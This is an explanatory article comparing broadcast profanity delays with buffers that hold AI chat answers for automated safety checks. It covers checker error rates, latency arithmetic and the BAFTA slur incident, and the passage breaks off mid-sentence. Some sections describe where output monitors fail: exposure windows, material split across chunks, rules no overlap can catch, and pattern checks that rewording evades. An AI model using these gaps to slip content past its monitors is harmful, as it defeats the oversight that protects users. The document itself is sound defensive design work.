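# Delaying AI outputs for inspection, compared with the broadcast delay

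## What a delay buffer is and how an AI answer reaches its user

A broadcast delay is the time a radio or television station leaves between a live event and its transmission so that someone can remove material before it reaches the audience. It may last a few seconds, as on a radio phone-in, or several hours, as when a network records an awards ceremony and airs it later that evening. A delay buffer holds the material during this time and releases it after a set period or when a check ends. An operator who hears something unacceptable can dump it, meaning discard it from the buffer so that it never airs.

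Companies that run AI systems have a similar problem. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produces text that its maker does not want anyone to read, such as instructions for a weapon, encouragement to self-harm, or a stranger's private details. The company cannot foresee every such answer, but all answers pass through its computers on the way to the user, and it can hold them there while another program inspects them. This works only if the inspection can finish before the delay spoils the answer's usefulness. A delay of a few seconds matters little to someone waiting for a long report, but it matters a good deal in a spoken conversation.

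### Live, short delay and recorded release

Material can reach an audience live, live with a short delay, or as a recorded release.

When a local television station interrupts its programmes with a live severe weather warning, the presenter's words reach viewers before an editor could react to them. The AI counterpart is a streamed chat answer, which the user sees piece by piece while the model is still generating the rest. The answer can still be checked as it streams. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an "asynchronous" mode in which the service sends each chunk of an answer to the user at once and scans it in the background. If the scan finds something inappropriate, the service blocks the chunks that follow, but it has already sent the earlier ones.

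With a short delay, a live feed goes out some seconds late so that an operator can cut it. The BBC added such a delay to its guidelines for live coverage of unfolding news in 2005 to give editors time to stop distressing images, according to TV Technology's *BBC news guidelines introduce delay*. It had considered the step since the school siege in Beslan, Russia, the year before. In its default, "synchronous" mode, AWS similarly collects one or more chunks of an AI answer in a buffer, scans them and then sends them on. The text still arrives in pieces while the model works on the rest, but a little later. A station's delay lasts a fixed number of seconds, after which the material leaves the buffer even if nobody was watching it, whereas AWS holds each chunk until the scan finishes.

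In a recorded release, the output is complete before anyone in the audience receives any of it. For example, the BBC aired the British Academy Film Awards (the BAFTAs) of February 2026 on a two-hour delay, as Good Morning America's *BBC apologizes after airing racial slur in 2026 BAFTAs broadcast* (2026) noted, and its editors worked on the recording first. An image generator that shows only the finished picture also makes a recorded release, as does a system that researches a question and then delivers a whole report. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does the same with text by default for programmers who build on its models. It generates the entire output before sending any of it back, according to its *Streaming API responses*.

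### How a chat answer reaches the screen

A language model writes in tokens. By OpenAI's rule of thumb for English, a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so a 750-word answer takes roughly 1,000 tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the work as two phases. The model first processes the tokens of the user's prompt, which it can do in parallel. It then generates the answer one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and the tokens before it. The part of the answer generated so far is called the prefix. When a user reads the opening sentence of a long streamed answer, the closing sentence often does not exist yet, so no inspector can have read it.

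Any hold for inspection adds to the wait users already have before the first word of an answer. Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, a guide for programmers who use the Claude models, defines the time to first token as the time from sending the prompt until the model generates the first token of its response. Longer prompts increase this time. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Epoch AI estimated 1.32 seconds with a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds with about 850,000, which is more text than *War and Peace*. Many current models also reason at length before they begin the answer, which adds to the wait. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore includes a second measure, the time to first answer token, which counts the time a model spends reasoning.

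Streaming does not make the model faster. It lets the user start reading sooner, and Anthropic recommends it for "perceived responsiveness". A rough calculation shows what the three ways of releasing an answer cost. Let *T* be the time to first token, *r* the number of tokens the model generates per second, *N* the length of the whole answer in tokens, *k* the number of tokens that fill the buffer, and *c* the time a check takes. The user sees the first words after about

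- *T*, if the answer goes out live;
- *T* + *k*/*r* + *c*, with a short delay;
- *T* + *N*/*r* + *c*, in a recorded release.

Suppose a system produces its first token after 1.3 seconds and then generates 100 tokens per second, the answer is 1,000 tokens long, the buffer holds 50 tokens, and the check takes 0.2 seconds. These are round numbers for illustration; real systems vary widely. The live answer starts to appear after 1.3 seconds, the briefly delayed one after 2 seconds and the recorded one after 11.5 seconds. The live answer is not complete until 11.3 seconds, so the recorded release gives the user the full text only 0.2 seconds later. The user loses the ten seconds they could have spent reading the answer as it appeared, but that loss is close to nothing for a picture or a computer file that is no use half-finished.

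### Checkers and their errors

The inspector in broadcasting is usually a person with a button, but for AI output it is mostly a checker, an automated classifier or second model that determines whether the output can be released. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that runs alongside the main model and checks both the user's prompt and the model's output, including output from image generators. The filter's core classifiers cover four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade each as safe, low, medium or high. OpenAI offers a separate moderation model that accepts text and images, but not audio. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and someone must decide what score is too high.

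That decision trades false alarms, which are acceptable outputs that the checker stops, against misses, which are unacceptable outputs that it lets through. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. As an example of a false alarm, OpenAI notes that a model's proper refusal of a dangerous request may still set off the moderation model because the refusal mentions the danger. The company advises programmers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

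Human checkers missed a racial slur in the BAFTA broadcast. John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette syndrome, involuntarily shouted a slur twice within ten minutes, Screen Daily reported. The BBC's editors removed one instance. They missed the other, according to an internal BBC email that Sky News saw, and it went out on BBC1 and on the American channel E!, Tsioulcas (2026) reported for NPR. Two hours was plainly enough time to cut the slur, since the same editors had cut the other one.

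In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) measured the error rates of StreamGuard, an automated checker they built to follow an answer token by token as it appears. On a set of 813 unsafe answers, the largest version reacted in time to 92.6%, reacted late to 2.5% and missed 4.9%. An earlier checker of about the same size, Qwen3Guard-Stream, missed 7.9% in its strict setting. StreamGuard also raised false alarms on 4.5% of a set of harmless answers whose wording resembles that of dangerous requests.

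Unsafe answers are rare in ordinary use, so even with rates this low, most of the answers a checker stops would be harmless. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a checker with StreamGuard's rates would catch about 95 of the 100 unsafe answers in every 100,000, and would also stop about 4,500 harmless ones. Only about one stop in fifty would be correct. The true figure should be better, because Kavumba and colleagues chose harmless answers that are easy to mistake for unsafe ones, unlike everyday answers about recipes or spreadsheets. Still, at a tenth of that false-alarm rate, the checker would stop more than four harmless answers for every unsafe one. Users whose harmless answers are stopped don't benefit from the delay, because they wait and then get no answer.

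Timing matters as well as accuracy. The StreamGuard test counted a detection as "in time" if it came by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe. If the answer were streaming live, the user could have read most of that sentence before the checker reacted. Kavumba and colleagues use the term "exposure window" for the time during which a user can see output that no checker has yet cleared. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and publishes software for checking model output, lets programmers send text first and check it afterwards, which can make this window long. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* warns that if a check then blocks the content, the user has already received everything up to that point. One of its sample configurations uses chunks of 200 tokens, so about 150 words could be on the screen before the check on them begins.

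A short delay closes the exposure window if the software releases nothing until its check has ended, and so does a recorded release with a check at the end. In blocking mode, every check finishes before the user sees anything, which removes the exposure that comes from showing text early. Anything the check misses still reaches the user, however long the software holds the answer, just as the slur got through after two hours. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to the company's checking software, therefore overstates the benefit when it credits blocking with "complete safety".

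### What an inspecting delay requires

For a delay to work as an inspection, and not merely as a wait, three things have to be true at once.

A delay buffer works only if the fault can be recognised during the delay. A listener can identify a swear word as soon as it is spoken, but many faults in an AI answer depend on words that come later. OpenAI warns programmers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate than complete ones. When a programmer requests OpenAI's moderation scores with a streamed answer, the scores arrive only after the model has generated the full text, by which time a two-sentence buffer would have released all but the last two sentences.

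The checker must also be able to judge the answer and act on that judgement before the delay runs out. For example, if Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the user's request goes through unfiltered. The only trace is an error message in the data that accompanies the answer, and the programmer's own software has to check for it. Microsoft could instead have held every answer until the filter responded, but then a fault in the filter would leave users without an answer.

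Finally, the delay must end before anyone needs the output. If a station holds a tornado warning for two hours to check the wording, the warning is useless to the people in the tornado's path.

A longer delay helps with recognition because the checker has more of the answer and more time to work before it must decide, but the user has to wait that much longer. OpenAI's guide recommends blocking where assurance and legal compliance are critical, and streaming where the risk is low and speed matters. This doesn't cover output that is both risky and urgent, such as a reply to someone who types that their father has collapsed and asks what to do.

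## How the broadcast delay works and why it sometimes fails

Radio phone-ins are an older example of risky output that cannot wait. A station does not know what a caller will say next, but the caller and host have to talk in real time to hold a conversation. The broadcast delay lets them talk normally while the audience hears them a few seconds later.

### Six seconds of tape

In 1952 the radio station WKAP in Allentown, Pennsylvania, started a phone-in show called *Open Mic*. The station's manager wanted the host to be able to remove a caller's swearing before it aired, so the chief engineer, Frank Cordaro, modified a tape recorder to delay the sound. In a tape recorder, the record head records sound onto moving tape and the playback head plays it back. Cordaro added a playback head outside the machine and ran the tape to it over rollers. The tape took six seconds to travel from the record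 head to the added head, and the station broadcast only the sound played back there.

The delay equals the length of tape between the two heads divided by the speed of the tape. At seven and a half inches per second, a common speed at the time, a six-second delay needs 45 inches of tape between the heads, which is why the rollers were needed.

By the usual account, the tape also made it legal for WKAP to air phone calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, did not allow stations to air live telephone conversations, but it allowed recordings if the caller heard a beep every 15 seconds. A call that had spent six seconds on tape counted as a recording. The media historian Halper (2017) gives a different account in *The Early Years of Call-In Talk Radio*. She writes that the FCC ruled in 1947 that a station had to sound a regular beep to warn callers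 that it was recording or broadcasting them, and that it kept the rule until 1972 despite frequent lobbying by broadcasters. That rule would have applied to both live and taped calls, so taping them would not have helped WKAP avoid it.

WKAP's claim to have aired the first phone-in is also doubtful. Halper found that KSTP in St Paul, Minnesota, put callers on the air in January 1929, when the singer Jack Little took calls during a guest appearance. Around 1960, managers at WCAU in Philadelphia still told the host of their new phone-in that nobody had done such a show before.

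### Dump and rebuild

A host using a tape delay could easily stop a word from airing, but resuming the programme took a while. Ed Harvey, the WCAU host, described the routine in Radio World's *Talk Radio*. He pressed a key labelled "Panic Button", which cut off both the caller and the tape. Listeners heard a few seconds of silence while the offending words moved past the playback head, and then an engineer restarted the delay. Some stations covered the gap with a bleep or a jingle.

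In 1977 Eventide, an American maker of audio equipment, replaced the tape with memory chips. According to Eventide's *Flashback #9.2*, each circuit board in its first digital unit, the BD955, held 0.8 seconds of sound, so eight boards held 6.4 seconds.

*Broadcast delay line* (Factor, 1981), the company's patent on the method, describes how the unit measures the incoming sound about 32,000 times a second and writes each measurement into the next place in its memory. When it reaches the end of the memory, it returns to the beginning and overwrites the oldest sound. To broadcast with a six-second delay, it reads from the place where it was writing six seconds earlier. The distance between where the unit writes and where it reads therefore sets the length of the delay.

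The dump button sets the delay to zero. The programme skips from what someone said six seconds ago to what someone is saying now. The sound in between never airs, and new sound eventually overwrites it in memory. No bleep is needed, and a listener may not notice the cut.

But the station is now live, with no protection against the next swear word, so the unit has to rebuild the delay while people are talking. Factor's method moves the reading position back by about eight milliseconds at a time and fades from the old position to the new one. Doing this during a pause in speech makes the pause slightly longer, and listeners hear nothing odd. Restoring 6.4 seconds takes about 800 of these jumps. The unit could also rebuild the delay by playing the sound slightly slower than it comes in, but that would lower the pitch of every voice, like a record played too slowly, and the pitch would jump back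 up once the delay was full.

For presenters who hardly paused, the unit could make its jumps at regular intervals, even during speech, though this reduced sound quality somewhat. Eventide's engineers calibrated the BD955 on broadcasts by Alison Steele, a New York disc jockey who left almost no gaps in her speech. If the operator set the delay to rebuild too fast, a presenter could sound drunk.

Later units use the same design but give the operator more control. Eventide's *BD600+ Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual* (2017) describes a machine that can hold up to 80 seconds of sound, though its factory settings are for an eight-second delay. On those settings, the dump button discards only the latest four seconds, so the station still has four seconds of delay. A "panic" button discards everything and plays a jingle while the delay refills. A "sneeze" button stops recording while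 a presenter coughs and uses some of the delay to cover the gap.

### The operator's time budget

An operator has to hear a word, recognise it as unacceptable and press the button before the word reaches the transmitter. If recognition takes *r* seconds from the start of the word and acting on it takes *a* seconds, the delay *D* has to be longer than both together:

*D* > *r* + *a*

At WCAU, Harvey had 3.5 seconds to do all of this while hosting the show. After what he called an unfortunate incident on a programme with the coach of the Philadelphia Eagles football team, the engineers halved the speed of the tape, which doubled the delay to seven seconds.

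The time the operator needs depends mostly on *r*, which varies with the fault. Harvey could recognise "damn" or "hell", both forbidden on air at the time, as soon as a caller said it. Libel takes longer to recognise because the operator has to hear most of a sentence, work out whom it accuses and consider whether it might be false. A seven-second delay therefore leaves little time to catch an accusation of fraud, though it is ample for a swear word.

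The machine's settings can further shorten the time the operator has to react. Suppose a BD600+ is running with its full eight-second delay, but each press of the dump button discards only the latest four seconds. If a caller swears and the operator presses dump three seconds later, the machine discards the swear word. If the operator takes five seconds, the word is still in the buffer and will air three seconds after the press unless the operator presses again. An operator who relies on a single press therefore has four seconds to react, although the display shows eight.

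The operator has the least time to react just after a dump. Suppose a station dumps a full seven-second delay and then rebuilds it by slowing the speech by 10%, so that each second on air carries nine-tenths of a second of talk. The delay grows by a tenth of a second every second and takes 70 seconds to reach seven again. An operator who needs three seconds to recognise a word and press the button would be too late to cut anything said in roughly the first half-minute. This gap matters because the caller who has just sworn may still be angry and on the line.

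The BD600+ rebuilds the delay more gradually, taking about 120 seconds to restore eight seconds, which means slowing the speech by about 7%. The default minimum safe delay is four seconds, and the dump button lights up only when the delay is at least that long. A station can also wire the unit to keep callers off the air until the delay is safe again, leaving the host to fill the time alone.

Software that holds back a chat answer can refill its buffer more easily than a radio station can. It can stop sending text for a second or two, and the reader sees only a brief pause, whereas a silence of that length on the radio sounds like a fault.

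### Why American stations wanted a delay

American stations had a financial reason to buy these machines. Federal law prohibits obscene, indecent or profane language on the radio, and the FCC can fine a station or refuse to renew its licence. In October 1973 the New York station WBAI played a recording of the comedian George Carlin's routine about words nobody could say on the air. A man who heard it in his car with his young son complained. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the FCC could act against such a broadcast even though it was not obscene, partly because radio reaches people in their homes and children can easily hear it. A delay would not have helped WBAI, which had chosen to play the record. But the ruling confirmed that the FCC could punish a station for indecent words, which any caller to a phone-in might say.

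Until 2004, the FCC was lenient about a single swear word that slipped out during a live programme. On 1 February 2004, at the end of the Super Bowl half-time show on CBS, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast for about half a second. In March, the FCC ruled that one swear word by the singer Bono during NBC's live broadcast of the 2003 Golden Globe awards was indecent. It later fined CBS $550,000 for the half-time show, but a federal appeals court threw out the fine because the FCC had changed its policy without fair warning. In 2006, Congress raised the maximum fine tenfold, to $325,000 for each violation.

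Broadcasters acted before the courts ruled. A week after the Super Bowl, CBS aired the Grammy awards with a delay of several minutes, and ABC put that month's Academy Awards on a five-second delay. Delays still have no standard length. Five to ten seconds is common for live talk and award shows, while a broadcaster that wants to edit the pictures as well as the sound may delay an event by minutes or hours.

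The fines also give an unsure operator good reason to press the button. A needless dump removes a few seconds of talk and the programme carries on, whereas a miss could cost the station hundreds of thousands of dollars. A false alarm does more harm when an AI checker blocks a whole answer, because the user may get nothing.

### Fox News and the Arizona car chase

Even a long enough delay helps only if someone notices the fault and someone with control of the output then stops it.

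On 28 September 2012 the American cable channel Fox News was showing live helicopter pictures of a police chase in Arizona. According to the presenter, Shepard Smith, the channel put the pictures on a five-second delay when the driver stopped and got out of the car, so that people in the studio would see anything terrible first and could cut away. The driver then killed himself. Smith had repeatedly told the control room to get off the picture, but it stayed on screen and viewers saw the death. Smith apologised on air soon afterwards, and a Fox News executive blamed human error.

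Smith recognised the danger, so the failure came after detection. He could ask for the cut, but someone else had to make it. When one person spots the fault and another controls the output, the response time includes passing on the request, understanding it and carrying it out. With a five-second buffer, a brief hesitation in the control room can use up the time saved by the presenter's quick reaction.

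A longer delay would probably have helped Fox News, as would a rule that staff cut the picture as soon as the presenter asks and discuss it afterwards. This rule would sometimes take harmless pictures off the air, but viewers of a car chase lose little if the channel returns to the studio a few seconds early.

### The BAFTA broadcast

The BBC's two-hour delay gave it much more time to edit the BAFTA film awards on 22 February 2026, and its staff knew what to listen for. John Davidson, the Tourette's campaigner whose life inspired the nominated film *I Swear*, was in the hall. The BBC's director general, Tim Davie, later told a committee of MPs that planning for Davidson's attendance had included briefing the audience, writing lines for the host, Alan Cumming, and agreeing to bleep or cut the strongest language, Screen Daily reported. Editors were already working through the recording because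 they had to cut about three hours of material down to fit a two-hour slot, according to RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026).

Davidson first shouted the slur while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting the award for visual effects. Davie wrote that nobody in the editing truck heard it on the live feed. About ten minutes later, Davidson shouted it again while Wunmi Mosaku was accepting the award for best supporting actress. This time the team heard it and cut it at once.

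Soon afterwards, BAFTA and others began telling the team that someone had shouted a racial slur during the ceremony. The editors had just removed a slur and assumed the reports were about that one. The warning had reached them well before the broadcast ended, but they took it as confirmation that they had done their job. If the warning had named the award or given a time, they could have gone back to that part of the recording and listened again.

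The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit, which investigates complaints about BBC programmes, found that the broadcast had breached editorial standards unintentionally. It believed the team's account for two reasons, which STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* (2026) quotes at length. The first slur was so indistinct that the team might well not have recognised it. And because the same people had cut the second slur immediately, the unit saw no reason to think that they had knowingly left the first one in. Their quick cut is persuasive evidence of their intentions, but it does not show that they listened carefully enough.

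RTÉ reported that the MPs had asked Davie how the slur could have aired "in spite of a two-hour time delay". After the editors missed the slur and misunderstood the warning, they had no reason to return to that part of the recording, however long the delay.

After the programme aired, viewers complained on social media, but the on-site team did not believe the slur was audible. The complaints unit called it a serious mistake to leave the unedited recording overnight on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. The BBC could not be sure that nobody would hear the word, and people who already knew about it were more likely to make it out. Prior knowledge also bears on the editors' mistake in the truck. They did not know there was a second slur, and an indistinct sound is easier to recognise when the listener knows what it is and where to find it.

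Someone with the authority to remove the programme also had to approve its removal. Staff discussed the matter overnight, and on Monday morning they took it to the BBC's chief content officer, who authorised the removal. The complaints unit put the decision at about 9.30am, while Davie wrote in his letter that the programme came down at 11.47am. If both times are right, the recording stayed up for more than two hours after the BBC had decided to remove it, about as long as the original delay.

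BAFTA commissioned its own review from the consultancy RISE Associates. The review found that BAFTA had not fully appreciated the risk of a live broadcast appearance and that staff had not passed early warning signs to more senior people (BAFTA, 2026). After the incident, the lack of a clear command structure limited BAFTA's response. The BBC has promised better real-time monitoring of what goes to air and clearer instructions on when to take a programme off iPlayer, according to Screen Daily (2026).

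An AI company that holds answers for inspection could make the same mistakes. If a checker reports only that an answer contains something dangerous, a reviewer may remove one bad passage and release another. A report that marks the exact words is harder to misread. The company also needs someone on duty at night who is allowed to block or remove an answer without waiting for a senior manager.

The BAFTA editors also faced complaints for cutting the words "Free Palestine" from the director Akinola Davies Jr's acceptance speech, which some viewers suspected was censorship. The complaints unit accepted that the editors had made the cut to save time, and it found no breach. But viewers at home could not have known the reason. Anyone who holds output back to remove slurs can also remove a political opinion, and the audience usually has to trust their explanation.

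Davidson said the BBC should have worked harder to keep his words off the air and asked why he had been sitting near a microphone. In October, TMZ's *Tourette's Activist John Davidson to Watch BAFTA Separately After N-Word Outburst* (2026) reported that he would return to the awards but watch from a separate space. If the microphones there are off, the editors will not need to cut anything he says from the broadcast.

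## Holding text back while the rest is being written

The BBC's editors worked on a recording of the BAFTAs, but a chat service that streams its answers has no finished text to edit. Its software has to check each answer while the model is still writing it, and the designer has to choose how often to run the check.

### When to check

The software can check an answer once at the end, after every chunk of a few words or sentences, or after every token. For a 160-token answer, that could mean one check, 16 checks (with 10-token chunks) or 160.

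A single check at the end takes the least work and lets the checker judge the whole answer, but the model may spend time finishing an answer that the checker then blocks. Checking every token lets the software stop the model much sooner, but in most of those checks the checker has to judge an answer that breaks off mid-phrase.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule between these two. Its checker, also called SentGuard, runs each time the model completes what the paper calls a sentence, meaning a chunk of text that ends at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or comma. "If the pipe is cold, wrap it first." therefore makes two chunks. In the paper's timing test, the average chunk was ten tokens long, or seven to eight words. The rule makes no exception for decimal points, so a chunk can end in the middle of a price. A shopping list without punctuation would make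 one long chunk, and the user would have to wait for all of it.

### SentGuard's waiting buffer

If a model writes 80 tokens per second in ten-token chunks, each chunk takes 125 milliseconds (ms) to write. A SentGuard check takes 36 ms on average.

The model writes the first chunk into a buffer that the user cannot see. At 125 ms the chunk is complete, and the software sends it to SentGuard with the user's question. The model starts on the second chunk without waiting for the result. At 161 ms SentGuard returns its verdict. If the verdict is "safe", the software shows the user the first chunk. By then the model has written two or three tokens of the second.

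The model completes the second chunk at 250 ms. SentGuard then reads the question and both chunks together, and the user sees the second chunk at 286 ms. These steps repeat until the answer ends, and the user is always a little over one chunk behind the model.

If the verdict is "unsafe", the software can stop the model and discard the chunk, along with anything the model has written since. The user keeps the earlier chunks. SentGuard can also return "uncertain", which Yu and colleagues mostly counted as unsafe in their streaming tests. SentGuard is a language model, and it writes its verdict before its reasons so that the software can act without waiting for the reasons.

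Stopping an unsafe answer early also saves the computing needed to finish it, which a single check at the end cannot do. Across five sets of test answers, SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after checking, on average, between 5% and 27% of the text. Stopping there saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer, depending on the set.

### How much time the checks add

Here *N* is the number of chunks in an answer, *t* is the time the model takes to write one chunk, and *g* is the time the checker takes to check one. Without checks, the answer takes *N* × *t* to write.

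If the model stops and waits for every check, the checks add *N* × *g* to the total time, where *N* is the number of chunks and *g* is the time each check takes. For an answer of 16 chunks and a check of 36 ms, that is 576 ms.

If the model keeps writing during the checks, most of this time disappears. As long as *g* is shorter than *t*, the checker finishes each chunk before the next one is ready. Only the last check has no writing to overlap with, so the checks add just *g*. If *g* is longer than *t*, chunks start to queue. The checker then falls another *g* − *t* behind with each of the *N* − 1 chunks after the first. One formula covers both cases:

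added time = *g* + (*N* − 1) × max(0, *g* − *t*)

At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 ms to write ten tokens. This is longer than a check takes, so checking adds only 36 ms, as it does at any lower speed. The checker starts to fall behind at about 278 tokens per second. At 320, a chunk takes 31.25 ms to write, the checker falls another 4.75 ms behind on each one, and the formula gives an added time of about 107 ms. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms for this speed. The difference is one chunk's 4.75 ms, so they may have counted one fewer delay. By either figure, overlapping the checks with the writing adds less than a fifth of the 576 ms that stopping for each check would add.

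Yu and colleagues simulated these delays by replaying finished answers at set speeds, rather than timing a live service. In a live service, many users may share one checker, and a check can take much longer at busy times. If each check took 108 ms, three times as long, the same answer at 160 tokens per second would arrive about 0.8 seconds late instead of 0.036 seconds.

The formula also assumes that all chunks are equally long. If the last chunk is only "Good luck!", the model may finish writing it before the checker has finished with the previous chunk. The last check then starts late, and the user waits slightly longer for the end of the answer than the formula gives.

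### When the first words appear

Holding the whole answer for one check also adds only 36 ms to the total time, but the user starts reading much later. The times in the table are for the same 160-token answer, measured from when the model starts writing.

| Tokens per second | First words, with the buffer | First words, if the software holds the whole answer | Time the buffer adds to the full answer |
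|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 s | 8.04 s | 36 ms |
| 80 | 0.16 s | 2.04 s | 36 ms |
| 160 | 0.10 s | 1.04 s | 36 ms |
| 320 | 0.07 s | 0.54 s | 107 ms |

NVIDIA's own timings, in *Working with Streaming Output*, show a similar gap. Over 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average time to first token was 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. However, the streaming runs used a setting that sends text to the user before checking it, so part of the gain came from showing unchecked text. A buffer of this kind, which holds each chunk until it has been checked, would have been slower to start.

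### Checking every token

The formula also works for a check after every token, if each token counts as a chunk. At 80 tokens per second, the model writes a token every 12.5 ms. Running SentGuard's 36 ms check on each one would add nearly 3.8 seconds to a 160-token answer that takes two seconds to write. Checking every token therefore needs a much faster checker.

In tests by Kavumba and colleagues, StreamGuard was fast enough to keep up with the models it checked. Each check took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms, depending on StreamGuard's size, while one model took 9.8 ms to write a token and a larger one took 99.2 ms. If the time per check divided by the time per token is below 1, the checker keeps up on average. This ratio was 0.97 for the largest StreamGuard with the faster model, which leaves almost no margin. If the ratio is above 1, a buffer has to release text at the checker's pace. For example,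 if a model writes a token every 10 ms and each check takes 20 ms, a ten-second answer takes twenty seconds.

All this assumes that the checker does not slow the model down. That is reasonable if each runs on its own graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, but a home computer usually has only one. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) found that a separate checker of the same size as the model cut the model's speed from 336 tokens per second to 181 when the two shared a GPU. SentGuard would also compete with the model for processing time on a shared GPU. The simulation could not show this because it fixed the model's writing speed in advance.

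Zibakhsh and colleagues' own checker, ToRA, avoids most of this added time by sharing the model's work. When a GPU serves one user, it spends most of its time fetching the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory, so it has computing power to spare. ToRA uses each weight it fetches for both writing and checking, and adds only 3.5% to the time per token. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals, added only 1.6% but caught fewer unsafe answers. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that another token-by-token checker added about 12%, increasing the time to write a 1,024-token answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds.

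ToRA's savings may not carry over to a large chat service. The accuracy tests used a very small model, and Zibakhsh and colleagues note that the advantage may shrink when a GPU handles many requests at once, because it then has less spare computing power. ToRA and the probe also need access to the model's internals. A business that rents a model over the internet receives only its text, so it would need a separate checker.

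Even a checker that runs on every token usually raises no alarm at the first unsafe one. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the checker that Kavumba and colleagues compared with StreamGuard, raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms. In Zibakhsh and colleagues' test, the alarm typically came seven tokens after the unsafe part began. By then, software that released each token as soon as the checker had read it would have shown the user about five words of the unsafe part.

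### Why chunks have to overlap

Checking text in chunks can miss material that is split between two chunks. For example, one chunk might end with the first eight digits of a bank card number and the next begin with the other eight. A checker that reads each chunk separately finds two short strings of digits, neither of which looks like a card number.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source software for checking model output, handles this by overlapping the chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens and an overlap of 50. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200. The second covers tokens 151 to 400, so it includes the whole card number. The software then sends the user only tokens 201 to 400, because the user already has the others. The overlap means the checker reads a quarter more text for each new chunk.

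A 50-token overlap is only about 37 words. If an answer names a person in its first paragraph and gives "her" address 300 tokens later, the check that covers the address may not include the name. Larger chunks help, and NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. It warns that 128-token chunks shorten the wait but may miss violations that span two chunks.

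These chunks are much longer than SentGuard's, which delays the first words if a programmer turns off the default of showing text before checking it. NVIDIA describes the extra wait as the time each check takes, but the first words also have to wait for the chunk to fill. At 80 tokens per second, a 200-token chunk takes 2.5 seconds to fill, and the 300-token chunks in NVIDIA's sample "safety-first" settings take 3.75 seconds. The 160-token answer from the SentGuard test would not fill a chunk of either size, so the user would see nothing until the model had finished.

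For some rules, no fixed overlap is long enough. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, considers a rule that forbids one phrase followed by another anywhere later on the same line. The model could always write more text between the two phrases than the overlap covers, so the checker would no longer have the first phrase when it reached the second.

SentGuard avoids this problem by rereading the whole answer so far at every check, but doubling the answer's length then roughly quadruples the reading. With chunks of 32 tokens, a 1,024-token answer needs 32 checks, which together cover 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the answer's length. The time also grows, though not necessarily as fast, because a checker can read many tokens in parallel. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a simulation with 32-token chunks in which a checker that reread everything took far longer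 as answers grew. SentGuard's 36 ms is an average for answers of about 160 tokens, so checks near the end of a much longer answer could take more time.

Alternatively, the checker can keep a record of what it has already read. Qwen3Guard-Stream does this and processes only the new token each time, so its total time grows almost in proportion to the length of the answer. Frost, whose company sells an AI system that uses such checks, built a simpler version that looks for exact patterns of words and keeps track of how much of each pattern has appeared so far. On a text of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, it took 30 ms, against 97 ms for rescanning everything. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster, at 12 ms against 29 ms, because there were so few rescans.

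Chunks can also end in the middle of a word. If a rule forbids "cat" as a whole word, Frost's software may block a chunk that ends in "cat" even if the next letter would have been an "s", because it checks the text as it stands. Waiting for that letter would avoid the false alarm, but the software would have to hold the end of the chunk a little longer. Frost's method also matches only the patterns someone has written down, so text that expresses the same thing in other words will pass.

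Neither an overlap nor a record of earlier text can take back words the user has already seen. In the card example, the second check can stop the last eight digits, but the first eight are already on the screen.

### A delay that follows the check

A broadcast delay lasts a fixed time, but SentGuard's buffer, like AWS's synchronous mode, holds each chunk until its check ends. A slow check therefore makes the user wait instead of letting unchecked text through. A designer can add a time limit, but must then decide what happens to a chunk whose check hasn't finished by then.

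A fixed seven-second delay has the advantage of letting a radio operator hear the end of a sentence and still cut its beginning before it airs. SentGuard's buffer releases each chunk as soon as it passes its check, while the model is already writing the next one. The software could instead hold each chunk until the next one has also passed. At 80 tokens per second, the first words would then appear after 0.29 seconds instead of 0.16, but the checker could catch a card number split across two chunks before the user saw any of it.

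## What a checker can tell from an unfinished answer

One extra chunk is enough to reveal a card number split between chunks, but it may not be enough to show what a sentence means. Suppose a garden centre wants to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice. The bot writes "You should water a cactus every day", and the checker must release or block those words. The advice is bad if the sentence ends there, but sound if the bot adds "if you want to kill it". The buffer holds the same words in both cases, so even a perfect checker could not tell the two answers apart without more text.

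Checking an unfinished answer adds errors of timing to the usual false alarms and misses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two: stopping an answer that would have stayed harmless, and stopping a harmful one only after the user has seen the harmful part. Its example is an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping it there could deny a chemistry student an ordinary explanation, while waiting could give someone else the first steps of the procedure.

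Checking an answer many times also gives the checker many chances to be wrong. SentGuard checks a 160-token answer about 16 times, and a single false alarm is enough to stop it. If each check raises a false alarm with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* checks stop a harmless answer with probability

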